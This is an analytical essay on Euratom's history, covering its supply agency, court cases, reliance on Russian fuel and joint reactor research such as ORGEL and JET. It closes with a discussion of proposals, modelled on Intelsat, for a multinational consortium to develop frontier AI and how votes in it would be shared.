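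American credit and guarantees reduced the risk to electricity companies, but the companies and other European investors still had to find most of the capital for reactors they no longer urgently needed. France under Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, also tried to avoid depending on the United States for civil nuclear technology. American-designed reactors later came to dominate in Western Europe, including in France, but Skogmar attributes this mainly to the market and not to Euratom.

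### France's bomb and West Germany's restraint

France tested its first atomic bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960, two years after the Euratom treaty came into force. Euratom had no power to stop the test because the treaty exempted defence. Spaak's proposed five-year moratorium might have delayed the test until 1963 if it had run from January 1958.

Krige's account of diverted resources therefore describes American intentions more accurately than French actions. The American refusal to share enrichment technology may have slowed the French programme more than Euratom did. Weapons designers much preferred highly enriched uranium for hydrogen bombs, and France had to build its own plant to make it. France first tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

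West Germany has never built a nuclear weapon, but several other restraints applied to it at the same time.

| Restraint | What it did | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Adenauer's promise of 1954 | Ruled out making nuclear weapons on West German territory | Sharing in production elsewhere |
| NATO | Gave West Germany American protection, with a US veto on the use of American weapons in Europe | What West Germany would do if it stopped trusting the United States |
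| Euratom | Inspected civil plants and material | A member's freedom to make weapons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Banned West Germany from making or acquiring nuclear weapons anywhere | The years before it ratified the treaty in 1975 |

Euratom could not have replaced Adenauer's 1954 promise, because any member could use its exemption for defence. Only that promise barred West Germany from using the exemption to build a bomb at home. Euratom also did not end German interest in nuclear weapons. In 1957 and 1958, as Euratom was being set up, France, West Germany and Italy discussed developing them jointly, until de Gaulle returned to power and broke off the talks.

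NATO probably did more than Euratom to reduce West Germany's reasons for wanting a bomb. The American guarantee protected West Germany against the Soviet Union, and building a weapon would have put that protection at risk. This effect is hard to measure separately, because West Germany's 1954 promise not to make nuclear weapons on its territory was part of the settlement that brought it into NATO.

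Euratom checked whether West Germany kept its promise. Skogmar concludes that the safeguards worked and that applying them became Euratom's real purpose until West Germany joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even without Euratom, American inspectors could have checked the material the United States supplied, but Euratom's inspectors also covered material from other sources. They visited civil plants in France as well as West Germany, which probably made inspection easier for the Germans to accept.

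## The Euratom Supply Agency: ownership without control

Euratom's inspectors checked where nuclear material went, and the treaty made the Community the legal owner of special fissile material. It also created the Euratom Supply Agency, which by its own account dates from 1 June 1960, and gave it the sole right to conclude contracts for uranium and nuclear fuel. No power company in the six member countries could legally buy reactor fuel without the Agency, but companies have nearly always chosen their own suppliers and agreed their own prices.

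### What the Community owns and what the Agency may do

Ownership is the weaker of the two powers. The holder can still use the material, and the Community pays nothing for its title, which Article 89 treats as a bookkeeping matter. Suppose a power company imports enriched uranium worth €30 million. The Agency credits the company with €30 million because the material has become Community property, and debits it the same amount because the material stays with the company, leaving a balance of zero. If the price then falls by a third, the company bears the €10 million loss.

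Legal title also does not let the Community decide how the material is used. Article 52, in the European Union's consolidated text, forbids the Agency from discriminating between users based on their intended use, unless that use is unlawful or breaks conditions set by an outside supplier. The treaty did not make a French bomb unlawful. The United States, which supplied its fuel for peaceful use only, therefore had more say over how Europeans used that fuel than the Community that owned it. The Community's ownership also does not cover material in a member's exempt defence programme.

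The Community has more control through safeguards than through ownership. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *EURATOM* notes that the European Commission can punish breaches with penalties ranging from a published warning to withdrawal of the nuclear material. Withdrawal does not depend on ownership, since it also applies to natural uranium, which the Community does not own.

The Agency's trading powers go further, because its right of option obliges producers in member states to offer it their ores and nuclear material before they use, move or store them. When the Agency exercises this option, it gains ownership of ore and the right to use special fissile material, which the Community already owns. But Article 62 lets producers keep special fissile material, such as plutonium from their reactors, that they need for their own programmes or those of closely connected companies.

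The Agency's exclusive right to conclude contracts covers supplies from inside and outside the Community. In the treaty's original design, users tell the Agency what they need, producers tell it what they can offer, and the Agency matches the two. If supply falls short, it divides what is available in proportion to the orders. If 150 tonnes were available and three buyers ordered 100, 60 and 40 tonnes, each would get three-quarters of its order, or 75, 45 and 30 tonnes.

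The Commission appoints the Agency's Director General, and it can issue directives to the Agency and veto its decisions. Unlike the three governments in Urenco, the member states have no vote on individual contracts.

### The dispute of 1956 and 1957

France was the main advocate of the monopoly. Its negotiators argued that a single supplier would guarantee everyone access without discrimination and make controls effective. Without controls, they said, the Americans would refuse to cooperate or impose their own. Deschamps, in *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, thinks France mainly wanted to prevent an independent German nuclear industry and to secure cheap material for its own, more advanced plants.

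On 13 and 14 December 1956, the French delegation asked for preferential supplies for ten years to meet the needs of its current programme, which made the French position harder to defend as a principle of equality. If the order for 100 tonnes in the example were French and were filled first, the other two buyers would have to share 50 tonnes, and each would get half of what it had ordered. The other delegations objected, particularly West Germany's, which wanted to build up its own industry.

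France replied that Community ownership and the monopoly were not negotiable, although Mollet had promised Adenauer exceptions only a month earlier. To break the deadlock, the delegation accepted three exceptions. A member could buy from a country outside the Community if Euratom's supplies were insufficient, too expensive, or offered on terms different from those on the world market.

Article 66 keeps the first two exceptions. If the Commission finds that the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices, users may contract directly with outside suppliers for a year. The Commission can extend this period, and it can object to any contract within a month. The article does not list world market terms as a separate ground.

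France and West Germany argued about ownership into January 1957. The heads of government settled the matter in Paris on 19 and 20 February, agreeing that Euratom would own special fissile material but not ores or natural uranium. This was a concession to West Germany, but it also suited France, whose reactors ran on natural uranium. The French would own their fuel, and the Community would own the plutonium it produced, as long as the plutonium remained in civil use.

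### A fuel purchase from start to finish

Suppose a Spanish power company needs 20 tonnes of reactor fuel. At the Euratom Supply Agency's published EU average proportions for 2025, this takes about 136 tonnes of natural uranium and 100,000 separative work units of enrichment. At the average long-term contract price of €131 a kilogram, the uranium costs about €18 million.

The company asks mining firms for offers, negotiates with one in Canada and signs a contract, all without the Agency's involvement. According to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Contract management*, the two firms then have ten working days to submit the contract, and the Agency has another ten to sign or refuse it, unless it needs more information. The contract is not valid in Community law until the Agency signs it. A contract for more than ten years also needs the Commission's authorisation. If the Agency refuses or adds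 conditions, it must give reasons. The company can appeal to the Commission, which must decide within a month, and after that to the courts.

The Agency neither pays for the uranium nor takes delivery of it. The company pays the mining firm and sends the uranium to a conversion plant, which turns it into gas, and then to an enrichment plant such as Urenco's at Almelo. Because the material returns to the same company, the enrichment contract counts as a service. The company only has to notify the Agency of this contract, and the Agency replies with a reference number.

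| Stage | Who decides | Who pays | Who holds the material | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying natural uranium | The power company and the mining firm; the Agency signs or refuses | The power company | The mining firm, then the conversion plant | The mining firm, then the power company |
| Enrichment | The power company and the enrichment firm; the Agency records the contract | The power company | The enrichment plant | The power company beforehand, the Community afterwards |
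| Use in the reactor | The power company, subject to safeguards | The power company | The power company | The Community |

The uranium thus changes owner inside the centrifuge plant without anyone buying it. Article 75 makes an exception for uranium that a foreign customer sends to Europe for processing and then takes back out; the Community does not own the product. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2006 that enrichment counts as processing, in a dispute between the Brazilian company Industrias Nucleares do Brasil, Siemens, the bank UBS and a Texas electricity company. The plant at Almelo could therefore hold two identical cylinders of enriched uranium, one owned by the Community and the other by an American power company.

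### How direct dealing became normal

The negotiators had designed the Agency for scarcity, but by the time it opened, uranium was plentiful and the United States was offering cheap enriched fuel. Every order could be filled, so there was no need to share out supplies in proportion, and matching buyers with sellers through a central office would only have slowed them down. The Agency therefore adopted a simplified procedure, under which users and producers negotiated freely and brought it the terms they had agreed. It amended its rules in 1975 and replaced them in 2021, but companies still buy fuel in much the same way.

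France turned against the monopoly it had once called non-negotiable. By the mid-1960s it had its own uranium mines and bomb, and it no longer needed the Agency to secure its supplies. De Gaulle's government also disliked giving European institutions power over French industry, and the need for the Agency's signature gave the Commission a say over French contracts.

Article 76 of the treaty allowed the Council, in which the member governments vote, to confirm the whole supply chapter seven years after 1 January 1958. If it did not, the governments were to adopt new provisions unanimously. January 1965 passed, and the Council had neither confirmed nor replaced the chapter. France therefore argued that the chapter had lapsed, and French contracts bypassed the Agency.

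### The court cases

The Commission took France to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 14 December 1971 that the supply chapter remained in force until the Council replaced it (Commission v France, Case 7/71). The Council has never done so. France had a reasonable point, since a clause about confirmation seems unnecessary if failing to confirm changes nothing. But Article 76 required new rules without ending the old ones in the meantime, and a lapse would have left the Community with no supply rules. The court also reasoned that the member states had set up the Community for an unlimited time and transferred powers to it, and that those powers could return to them only if the treaty expressly provided for it.

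The ruling preserved the Agency's power to conclude contracts, and French companies had to accept it. The original system did not return, however, because the Agency still let companies everywhere find their own suppliers. For about two decades, the main question was whether the Agency could still refuse a contract that two parties had negotiated.

Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, a German nuclear power company, tested this in late 1993. It had agreed to buy natural uranium from a British supplier, which was to get it from the former Soviet Union, whose successor states were selling it very cheaply. The Agency was trying to limit each power company's dependence on that source to about a quarter of its needs. It would conclude the contract only if the uranium came from somewhere else, which removed the main attraction of the deal.

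The company appealed to the Commission, which rejected its complaints in two decisions in February 1994. It then lost in the Court of First Instance on 25 February 1997 and, on appeal, in the Court of Justice on 22 April 1999. The company could point to Article 61, which obliges the Agency to fill all orders unless legal or material obstacles prevent it, and to Article 65, which lets the Agency choose where supplies come from if the user gets terms at least as good. The courts held that the Agency had wide discretion in supply policy and could oppose imports that would make the Community too dependent on one source.

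A Portuguese mining company, Empresa Nacional de Urânio, could not sell its uranium and argued that the Agency should use its powers to find buyers for it within the Community. The Commission refused in July 1993, and the company lost in the Court of First Instance in 1995 and the Court of Justice in 1997. The judges found that the treaty did not guarantee European producers a market.

Together, the two cases left the Agency free to intervene or stay out, with the courts checking only for serious errors. This freedom is useful to a supply agency, but it gives companies little certainty, because buyers cannot know in advance that the Agency will accept a cheap contract and producers cannot count on it to protect them from cheap competition.

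### Reducing dependence on Russia

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave the Agency a stronger reason to use its power than it had in 1993. In a conference presentation, the Agency's Director-General, Hübel (2025), listed diversification of supply first among its responsibilities, ahead of the exclusive right to conclude contracts. The next table gives Russia's share of deliveries to EU power companies.

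| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural uranium | 23.5% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| Conversion | 25.5% | 22.4% | 24.4% |
| Enrichment | 38% | 23.6% | 22.6% |

The 2023 and 2024 uranium figures and the 2023 conversion figure come from vaee's *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*, which draws on the Euratom Supply Agency's annual report. The 2023 enrichment figure is from the think tank Bruegel, cited in IENE's *EU Pushes Back Proposals to Curb Reliance on Russian Nuclear Fuel*. The other figures are the Agency's own.

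The Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) credits power companies and others in the market with significant progress, but most of that progress came in a single year. In 2025 the quantity of Russian uranium rose by 7 per cent and that of Russian enrichment by 12 per cent. Russia's share of enrichment fell only because companies bought more enrichment overall. Some of the increase may have gone into storage, because companies have been building up stocks since the invasion.

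Early figures for 2026 also suggest an increase. *Евросоюз нарастил закупки обогащенного урана из России почти в 8 раз* (Фещук, 2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti based on Eurostat data, puts EU purchases of Russian enriched uranium at €163.5 million from January to April, 7.9 times the amount a year earlier. France bought about 86 per cent of it. Fuel deliveries are irregular, so these four months may not be typical of the year.

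The European Commission's *Roadmap towards ending Russian energy imports* (2025), published in May, set out a plan to use the Agency's power openly. The Agency would stop approving new contracts with Russian suppliers, or extensions of old ones, from a date still to be set, but deliveries under existing contracts would continue. The plan cited Article 52, on which the Agency's monopoly has rested since 1958. The Commission also intended to use trade measures to make Russian enriched uranium less competitive.

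The Commission promised the proposals for June 2025, but the legislation it presented that month covered oil and gas and left nuclear energy for later (Euronews, 2025). In July, Rinaldi (2025) reported in *EU to present plan to phase out Russian nuclear imports in September* that the nuclear text was finished and the Commission was waiting for a better political moment. It was still waiting on 7 December 2026, when Говорит Москва's *В ЕК заявили о продолжении разработки ограничений на импорт ядерного топлива* (2026) quoted a Commission spokeswoman saying that no dates had been set.

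The delay is partly political. Hungary opposed the plan, according to World Nuclear News' *EU seeks to end all energy imports from Russia*. But its opposition need not block the plan, because Article 53 lets the Commission issue directives to the Agency without a vote of the member states, whereas EU sanctions need unanimity. The Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems judgments also suggest that the courts would give the Agency considerable room to refuse Russian contracts, although a permanent ban on one country would be easier to challenge than a condition in a single contract.

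The physical obstacles are harder to remove. Five member states (Bulgaria, Czechia, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia) have Russian-designed reactors, which traditionally used fuel from a Russian supplier. Power companies in four of them have signed contracts for non-Russian fuel since 2022, but each country has to test and license the new fuel before it can replace the old. Western conversion and enrichment plants cannot yet meet all the demand. In its roadmap, the European Commission expected no new European enrichment capacity before 2027 and no new conversion capacity until the early 2030s.

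The Agency also could not stop all of the trade with Russia by refusing to sign contracts. It has to conclude any contract to buy enriched uranium from Russia, but when a company sends its own uranium there for enrichment and takes it back, Article 75 requires only a notification. The Commission can stop such an arrangement only if it doubts that the processing will be efficient, safe and free of losses. A ban would therefore need other legislation to cover these services, in which Russia's share is larger than it is in uranium itself.

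### What the reserve is worth

The Agency's contracting power has proved useful, although the Agency has seldom used it to refuse a contract. The power survived thirty years of plentiful uranium partly because companies had to keep submitting their contracts. In 2025 the Agency processed 266 contracts, amendments and notifications. It learns from these filings who depends on whom, and a company that submits every contract cannot easily claim that the requirement for the Agency's signature has lapsed. If France had won in 1971, the Agency would probably have had neither the information nor the authority to impose its condition on Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems.

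But the Agency's power to block purchases works best before an emergency. In 1993 the German company could replace the cheap uranium with uranium from elsewhere, so the Agency's intervention cost it money without threatening its reactor. In 2025 refusing a contract could have left a reactor without fuel, which is why the Commission hesitated. The Agency has no mines or enrichment plants of its own to supply an alternative. A strict limit on Russian enrichment would have been most useful in the 1990s and 2000s, when depending on Russia seemed cheap and fairly safe and there was little political pressure to act.

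Community ownership has been much less useful than the Agency's right to conclude contracts. The diversification policy relies on that right and would work the same way if the companies owned their enriched uranium outright. Title to chips or model weights would be just as weak without possession or a right of use.

Ownership would add little protection if Russia suddenly stopped deliveries. At the end of 2025, EU power companies held uranium equivalent to 42,522 tonnes, enough for more than three reloads of their reactors on average, but some had enough for only one. The Community already owns the enriched part of these stocks, but ownership alone would not let it move fuel from a company with plenty to one running out. The Commission may set up its own emergency stocks if the Council approves the financing.

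## Euratom's joint reactor research and its national rivals

Euratom had laboratories and a research budget but no fuel plants of its own. Its founders wanted the six members to catch up with the United States and Britain in nuclear knowledge and to build their own nuclear industry. According to Guzzetti's *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (1995), nobody settled whether joint research should serve these aims by extending national programmes, filling the gaps between them or coordinating them, and Euratom tried to do all three.

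### Budgets and laboratories

Euratom's first research programme, from 1958 to 1962, had a budget of 215 million units of account, each worth about one US dollar. The second, from 1963 to 1967, had 425 million. Guzzetti puts the first budget at less than a quarter of what the members were spending nationally on the same research, which implies national spending of more than 860 million.

The next table compares these budgets with the cost of single projects. The figures come from Guzzetti and from *The ORGEL Project* (Leny and Orlowski, 1971). Leny and Orlowski ran ORGEL, the reactor that Euratom developed itself.

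| Programme or project | Period | Cost in millions of units of account |
|---|---|---:|
| Euratom's first programme | 1958–62 | 215 |
| Euratom's second programme | 1963–67 | 425 |
| ORGEL | 1959–69 | up to 150 |
| French fast reactors, without the Phénix prototype | to 1969 | nearly 200 |
| West German fast-reactor studies, without a demonstration reactor | 1960–67 | about 75 |
| British advanced gas-cooled reactor | to the late 1960s | about 300 |

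The project totals leave out different costs, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, France's fast-reactor project cost nearly as much as Euratom's whole first programme, although Euratom paid part of that project's cost.

Euratom had its own Commission until 1967, when that body merged into the joint European one. Euratom's Commission gave up the idea of one large new research centre and instead took over or added to national sites. The resulting Joint Research Centre had its main site at Ispra in Italy, an institute for plutonium and similar elements at Karlsruhe in West Germany, a measurement bureau at Geel in Belgium and a general laboratory at Petten in the Netherlands. Talks about a French site at Grenoble failed. CVCE attributes the scattering to each member's wish to get something back for its contribution, while Guzzetti also mentions the time and money saved by using existing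 sites. The centre had 1,466 scientific and technical staff in 1961, more than half of them at Ispra.

Over half of Euratom's research money went to outside bodies. Between 1958 and 1967 it spent about 350 million units on contracts. About 850 small research contracts took 30 per cent of this, an average of about 120,000 units each. About 70 contracts of association took the rest, an average of 3.5 million units each. Under these, Euratom joined a national project, sent some of its own staff and paid about 40 per cent of the cost.

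### ORGEL

Most reactors need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily, and a coolant, which carries the heat away. Ordinary water can serve as both, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel has to be enriched. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each have an extra neutron, absorbs far fewer. A heavy-water reactor can therefore run on natural uranium, so in 1959 it offered Europe a way to avoid depending on American enrichment.

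Heavy water is less convenient as a coolant because it has to be under high pressure to stay liquid at useful temperatures, and any leak is expensive. ORGEL's designers kept it as the moderator and used an oil-like organic liquid to cool the fuel. The liquid could leave the reactor at about 400°C and less than 20 atmospheres. The designers hoped this would let them use cheap metals and methods from the oil industry.

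The Commission had first tried to unite the members behind a single heavy-water design. France was already working on one that used carbon dioxide as the coolant, and Siemens was developing another for the West German government. After the attempt failed, the Council chose ORGEL, a design that neither country was developing. The Council thus avoided choosing between France and West Germany, but neither country's industry had much stake in the project. The French atomic energy agency approved of it. German industry objected that a publicly funded body should not develop power reactors, and the West German government, which had initially been reserved about the project, came to oppose it.

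ORGEL's managers called early on for a reactor to test its fuel. The Commission took 29 months to decide, partly because of rival proposals to use existing reactors or build a small complete power reactor. It approved the test reactor, ESSOR, in October 1962. Budget officials then wanted each year's spending to stay close to a fifth of the five-year total, although construction costs peak soon after work begins. The Commission took another eight months to decide how to divide the contracts for the control system.

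ESSOR nevertheless achieved a chain reaction in March 1967, within 20 days of the date set in 1962. Staff shortages and price rises then delayed full power until 19 June 1969. Leny and Orlowski estimate that various kinds of resistance delayed the project by at least three years. They had an interest in blaming the procedures rather than their own design, but the dates largely support their account.

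In September 1964 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, visited Brussels and proposed cooperation between ORGEL and a similar American project. The Euratom Commission took five months to send even a provisional reply, and the members then argued about a draft agreement for 22 months. Guzzetti attributes the deadlock to France, which did not want to give American competitors Europe's lead in heavy-water technology. The United States cancelled its project in March 1967, before the members had agreed.

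The Commission also had trouble interesting industry. When it presented ORGEL to companies and power producers in October 1965, they could already buy several kinds of light-water reactor, the American type that uses ordinary water. In 1967 it offered to pay firms to design a prototype, but only the consortium that had worked on ESSOR responded. The consortium submitted a 250-megawatt design at the end of 1968. The price was fair for a prototype, but the electricity would have cost more than electricity from a large reactor of a proven type. Cheaper fuel would have required a production line supplying several ORGEL stations, and no power company was ready to order even one.

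The design also weakened the original argument for ORGEL. The consortium chose fuel with 1.28 per cent uranium-235, nearly twice the natural proportion, so Europe's alternative to American enriched-uranium reactors would also have needed enriched uranium.

The Commission ended the project on 30 June 1969, eleven days after ESSOR reached full power. The only test circuit then running in ESSOR was for an Italian national reactor. By October, light-water reactors operating, under construction or on order worldwide had a combined capacity of 82,000 megawatts.

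The technical case for ORGEL is hard to judge because nobody built the prototype. Leny and Orlowski still considered its prospects good, although they had given up the original metal fuel in 1962 and later the aluminium-based pressure tubes, which proved too weak. The project also had too little money for its aim. Euratom's research director, Jules Guéron, thought taking a completely new reactor from first experiments to a working plant would cost at least 400 million units. ORGEL cost at most 150 million, and some of that went on equipping the laboratories at Ispra.

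### Common money for separate fast reactors

If ORGEL failed only because it was the wrong reactor, Euratom should have done better with the fast breeder, which the larger members all wanted. A fast breeder has no moderator, and its fast neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium, so it can produce more fuel than it uses. In the early 1960s France, West Germany and Italy each had a fast-reactor programme, and Euratom signed a contract of association with each. Euratom's second programme set aside 73 million units for fast reactors, more than for ORGEL.

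Nau (1972), in *The Practice of Interdependence in the Research and Development Sector*, describes how the associations worked. A committee with equal numbers of Commission and national members supervised each one. Its decisions needed a majority that included at least one member from each side, so either side could block a decision by voting together against it. The head of the national programme also ran the joint work day to day. A liaison group connected the three associations, but it could only review their work and exchange information.

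The contracts covered research up to the construction of a prototype. Each side had to propose any new work for joint action before starting it, but could go ahead alone if the other could not pay. The Treaty of Almelo was stricter because it barred Urenco's partners from competing with their joint company.

Euratom's money mostly stayed in the country that ran the project. No association spent more than 10 per cent of its funds abroad. West Germany spent barely 1 per cent on foreign firms, and Italy spent nothing. When a Belgian firm underbid the German company ALKEM for one set of contracts, ALKEM matched the Belgian price and won, but its costs later rose by 75 per cent.

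Few researchers moved between the associations either. Only one employee of the French agency went to Karlsruhe, and no German had an official posting at Cadarache, where France was building its experimental fast reactor, Rapsodie. A German research newsletter warned in 1962 that close integration could turn German scientists into "mere handymen of their French colleagues". West Germany planned other reactors that it could later convert to serve the same purpose as Rapsodie in its own programme. Its research ministry followed a rule that whatever it did internationally, it should do at home on at least twice the scale.

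The associations were still useful to the governments. West German authorities granted research money one year at a time, whereas Euratom's funds ran for five years, which made large projects easier to plan. Nau admits that, judging by the number of meetings, reports and staff exchanges, European researchers might have seemed closer than ever. But these contacts did not produce a common reactor. *Framing Prototypes* (Jobert and Le Renard, 2014) reports that by the late 1960s several European countries expected fast reactors to be ready for the market soon. France went ahead with its own prototype, Phénix, while West Germany formed a separate enterprise with Belgium and the Netherlands, in which it held 70 per cent and they held 15 per cent each.

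### Fair returns and the budget crisis

France and West Germany each paid 30 per cent of Euratom's research budget, Italy 23, Belgium 9.9, the Netherlands 6.9 and Luxembourg 0.2. Italy and the Benelux countries had no large reactor programmes and feared that they were paying for research that French and German companies would use, so they demanded a "fair return" (*juste retour*), meaning contracts or facilities at home worth about as much as their contributions. France replied that these countries could expect knowledge in return, and that contracts should go to the most experienced organisations.

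A fair return is easier to arrange across a whole budget than within each project. A country that pays 23 per cent of the budget may get its money back by hosting one large laboratory. When officials apply the rule to every project, the manager of a 10-million-unit project has to place 2.3 million units of work in that country, even if its firms are not the best. Leny and Orlowski report that from 1961 they had to apply the rule within ORGEL, and that a procedure introduced in 1962 made awarding contracts extremely slow. Under its permanent rules, Intelsat avoided this problem by awarding contracts on quality, price and delivery.

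The dispute reached a crisis over the second programme. Prices had risen, and the Commission asked for about 50 million units more. In May 1965 the member governments sent their foreign ministers to the Council instead of their research ministers. France complained that Euratom had scattered its money over minor projects and done too little to resist American companies. West Germany attacked French-style state control, while Italy and the Benelux countries wanted to build up nuclear power quickly with American reactors, then the cheapest on the market.

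The eventual compromise added only 5.5 million units and moved 34.8 million from other work to Ispra and ORGEL, fast reactors and fusion. By then the Council needed unanimity for important decisions. Because of long arguments over the annual budgets, 1965, 1966 and 1967 all began with emergency monthly funding, which did not allow new projects to start.

The second programme ended in December 1967 without a successor. For the next five years, Euratom worked mainly on one-year budgets that kept existing work going. From 1969 it also ran supplementary programmes, which members could choose to join. Only the Netherlands and West Germany, for example, paid to run the test reactor at Petten. Optional programmes let work continue when the six could not agree, but a laboratory could lose a member's support from one year to the next. The Council did not adopt another multi-year programme for the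 research centre until February 1973.

### Why joint reactor research failed

French policy made the crisis worse. De Gaulle wanted Europe to remain a meeting place for national governments, and in 1962 he replaced Euratom's French president, Étienne Hirsch, after a dispute over inspections. Nau, citing the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman's 1967 study of Euratom, notes that France opposed Euratom's support for industrial power stations because four of the five Euratom was then helping were of American design. But French policy does not explain why ORGEL had no customer. France wanted Euratom to concentrate its research on ORGEL, fast reactors and fusion, while West Germany was ORGEL's most persistent opponent, Belgium renounced any interest in heavy-water reactors, and Italy turned to a design of its own.

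The second programme divided its money among 18 objectives, which supports the French complaint that Euratom scattered its efforts. Poor project choice explains much more about ORGEL than about fast reactors, which France, West Germany and Italy all considered important but still developed separately.

Industrial competition fits the fast-reactor case better. Nau (1975), in *Collective responses to R&D problems in Western Europe*, compares the creation of Euratom in the 1950s with its members' resistance to new joint bodies between 1968 and 1973. He concludes that governments create such bodies more readily when their aims and resources differ and complement one another, and that they compete when they have similar strengths and want the same thing. Guzzetti's account suggests a limit to this argument, because unequal resources also caused trouble once Euratom existed. France and West Germany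 were strong enough to compete with each other, while the smaller members feared subsidising both.

The members also had no urgent shared need for a European reactor. Coal and oil were plentiful, and any member that wanted nuclear power could buy an American design. France itself gave up natural-uranium reactors in 1969. Competition and this lack of need explain most of the failure. The larger members wanted their own version of any reactor that looked likely to sell, and nobody wanted to pay for a prototype of one that didn't.

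### JET as a test

Euratom organised research on nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, in much the same way as its work on fast reactors. It signed contracts of association with national laboratories and set up a liaison group without creating a large central laboratory. National rivalry arose here too. German laboratories refused to work as subcontractors of the French agency, so Euratom signed with them directly. By the end of 1962 it had contracts with five laboratories in four countries. The fusion programme continued through the crisis of the late 1960s, although it lost a year.

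In 1968 Soviet scientists reported striking results from a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to hold very hot gas. Euratom then paid 45 per cent of the cost of new tokamaks in France, West Germany and Italy. It also helped about a thousand researchers work temporarily in one another's laboratories. The laboratories also wanted a much larger machine, which none could build alone. A joint team began designing it, the Joint European Torus (JET), in 1973. Euratom would pay 80 per cent of the estimated construction cost of 135 million units, the host country 10 per cent and the laboratories 10 per cent.

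Disagreement over the site nearly ended the project. The competition narrowed to Garching in West Germany and Culham in Britain, which had joined the Community in 1973. Research ministers met six times over the question, foreign ministers twice and heads of government once. Culham won in October 1977. Guzzetti attributes the settlement to the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt's gratitude for British help in freeing hostages from a hijacked airliner.

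JET's builders finished the machine on time and within budget, and it first produced a current in hot gas in June 1983. In November 1991 it produced about 2 megawatts of fusion power during a two-second test, which no machine had done before.

JET's management differed from ORGEL's in ways that probably helped. JET was a Joint Undertaking, a legal form in the Euratom treaty that gave it its own organisation, and its staff could return to their old laboratories. The national laboratories had also helped to plan JET, which gave them a reason to support it. But similar contracts and liaison arrangements had failed to unite the fast-reactor programmes, so organisation alone cannot explain the difference in outcome.

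The largest difference was commercial. Scientists did not expect fusion power for decades, so no company was about to lose a market to its partners. A national laboratory could also keep its own smaller tokamak while using JET. Frontier AI is closer to the fast-reactor case because companies already sell frontier models.

JET also had an easier goal, because it had to work only as an experiment, while ORGEL was supposed to lead to power stations that companies would buy. ESSOR, too, achieved its first chain reaction almost exactly on schedule, and JET has not led to a commercial power station either.

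## Proposals for a multinational frontier AI consortium

Researchers have proposed several kinds of multinational consortium for frontier AI, and the most detailed plan is modeled on Intelsat. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought made the historical case for it in March 2025, writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically useful mental work. They argue that the United States gained by sharing a satellite system it could have built alone. They expect a joint AGI project to bring the country allied researchers and chips, more influence over how AI develops, and wider acceptance of its lead.

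A single case is weak evidence that a leading state would make the same choice again, and MacAskill and Hadshar list several differences. AGI would have far more military value than communications satellites, private companies own almost all the chips, and the economic prize is much larger. They think the larger prize could make agreement easier, since even a small share might satisfy an ally. But the leading state would also give up more with each share. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow would also have less reason than the United States had in 1964 to trade later influence for early control.

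They conclude only that governments should consider Intelsat alongside the usual models, which are the wartime Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN. They leave open whether a joint AGI project is a good idea.

### A draft treaty modelled on Intelsat

MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. The nine founding states would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea). MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its role in chipmaking, to improve the chances that China will join. Other countries and large companies could buy shares later, but companies would have no vote.

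The consortium would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and would own the resulting models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the project to have a long enough lead to slow down or pause at dangerous moments, and accepts that the project would make AGI arrive sooner. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight junior founders, with 15 per cent of the shares between them, would owe about $150 billion of that.

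Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The main text presents this as a ban, but the draft treaty would let a member use more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model if the consortium approved and could verify that the model was not learning to automate AI research. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains this exception by arguing that a joint project should restrict abilities that speed up AI development and encourage useful ones such as forecasting, though Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the two.

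Several provisions guard against the United States seizing the project once AGI exists. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, at least six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. MacAskill suggests using secret sharing, in which any six pieces rebuild the secret but any five reveal nothing. He doubts that the United States would accept shared kill switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

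Non-member countries could be "in good standing" if they did no unauthorised frontier training and did not attack members. They would receive some shares, restricted API access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and they could trade in AI products. The consortium would exclude all other non-members from AI-related trade.

MacAskill thinks the United States would gain money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, bar their citizens from working on American projects or build a rival. He concedes many of these threats look very unlikely today and expects them to become plausible only if governments believe that AGI is close. He thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires little of the United States.

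### Who could outvote the United States

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half according to population. Later buyers could acquire the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority.

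Whether the United States could also make major decisions alone depends on which shares carry votes. Shares that companies buy do not. It is unclear whether the shares that countries in good standing receive carry votes, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

| Shares that carry votes | Total | American share of the vote | Extra points the United States needs for two-thirds |
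|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
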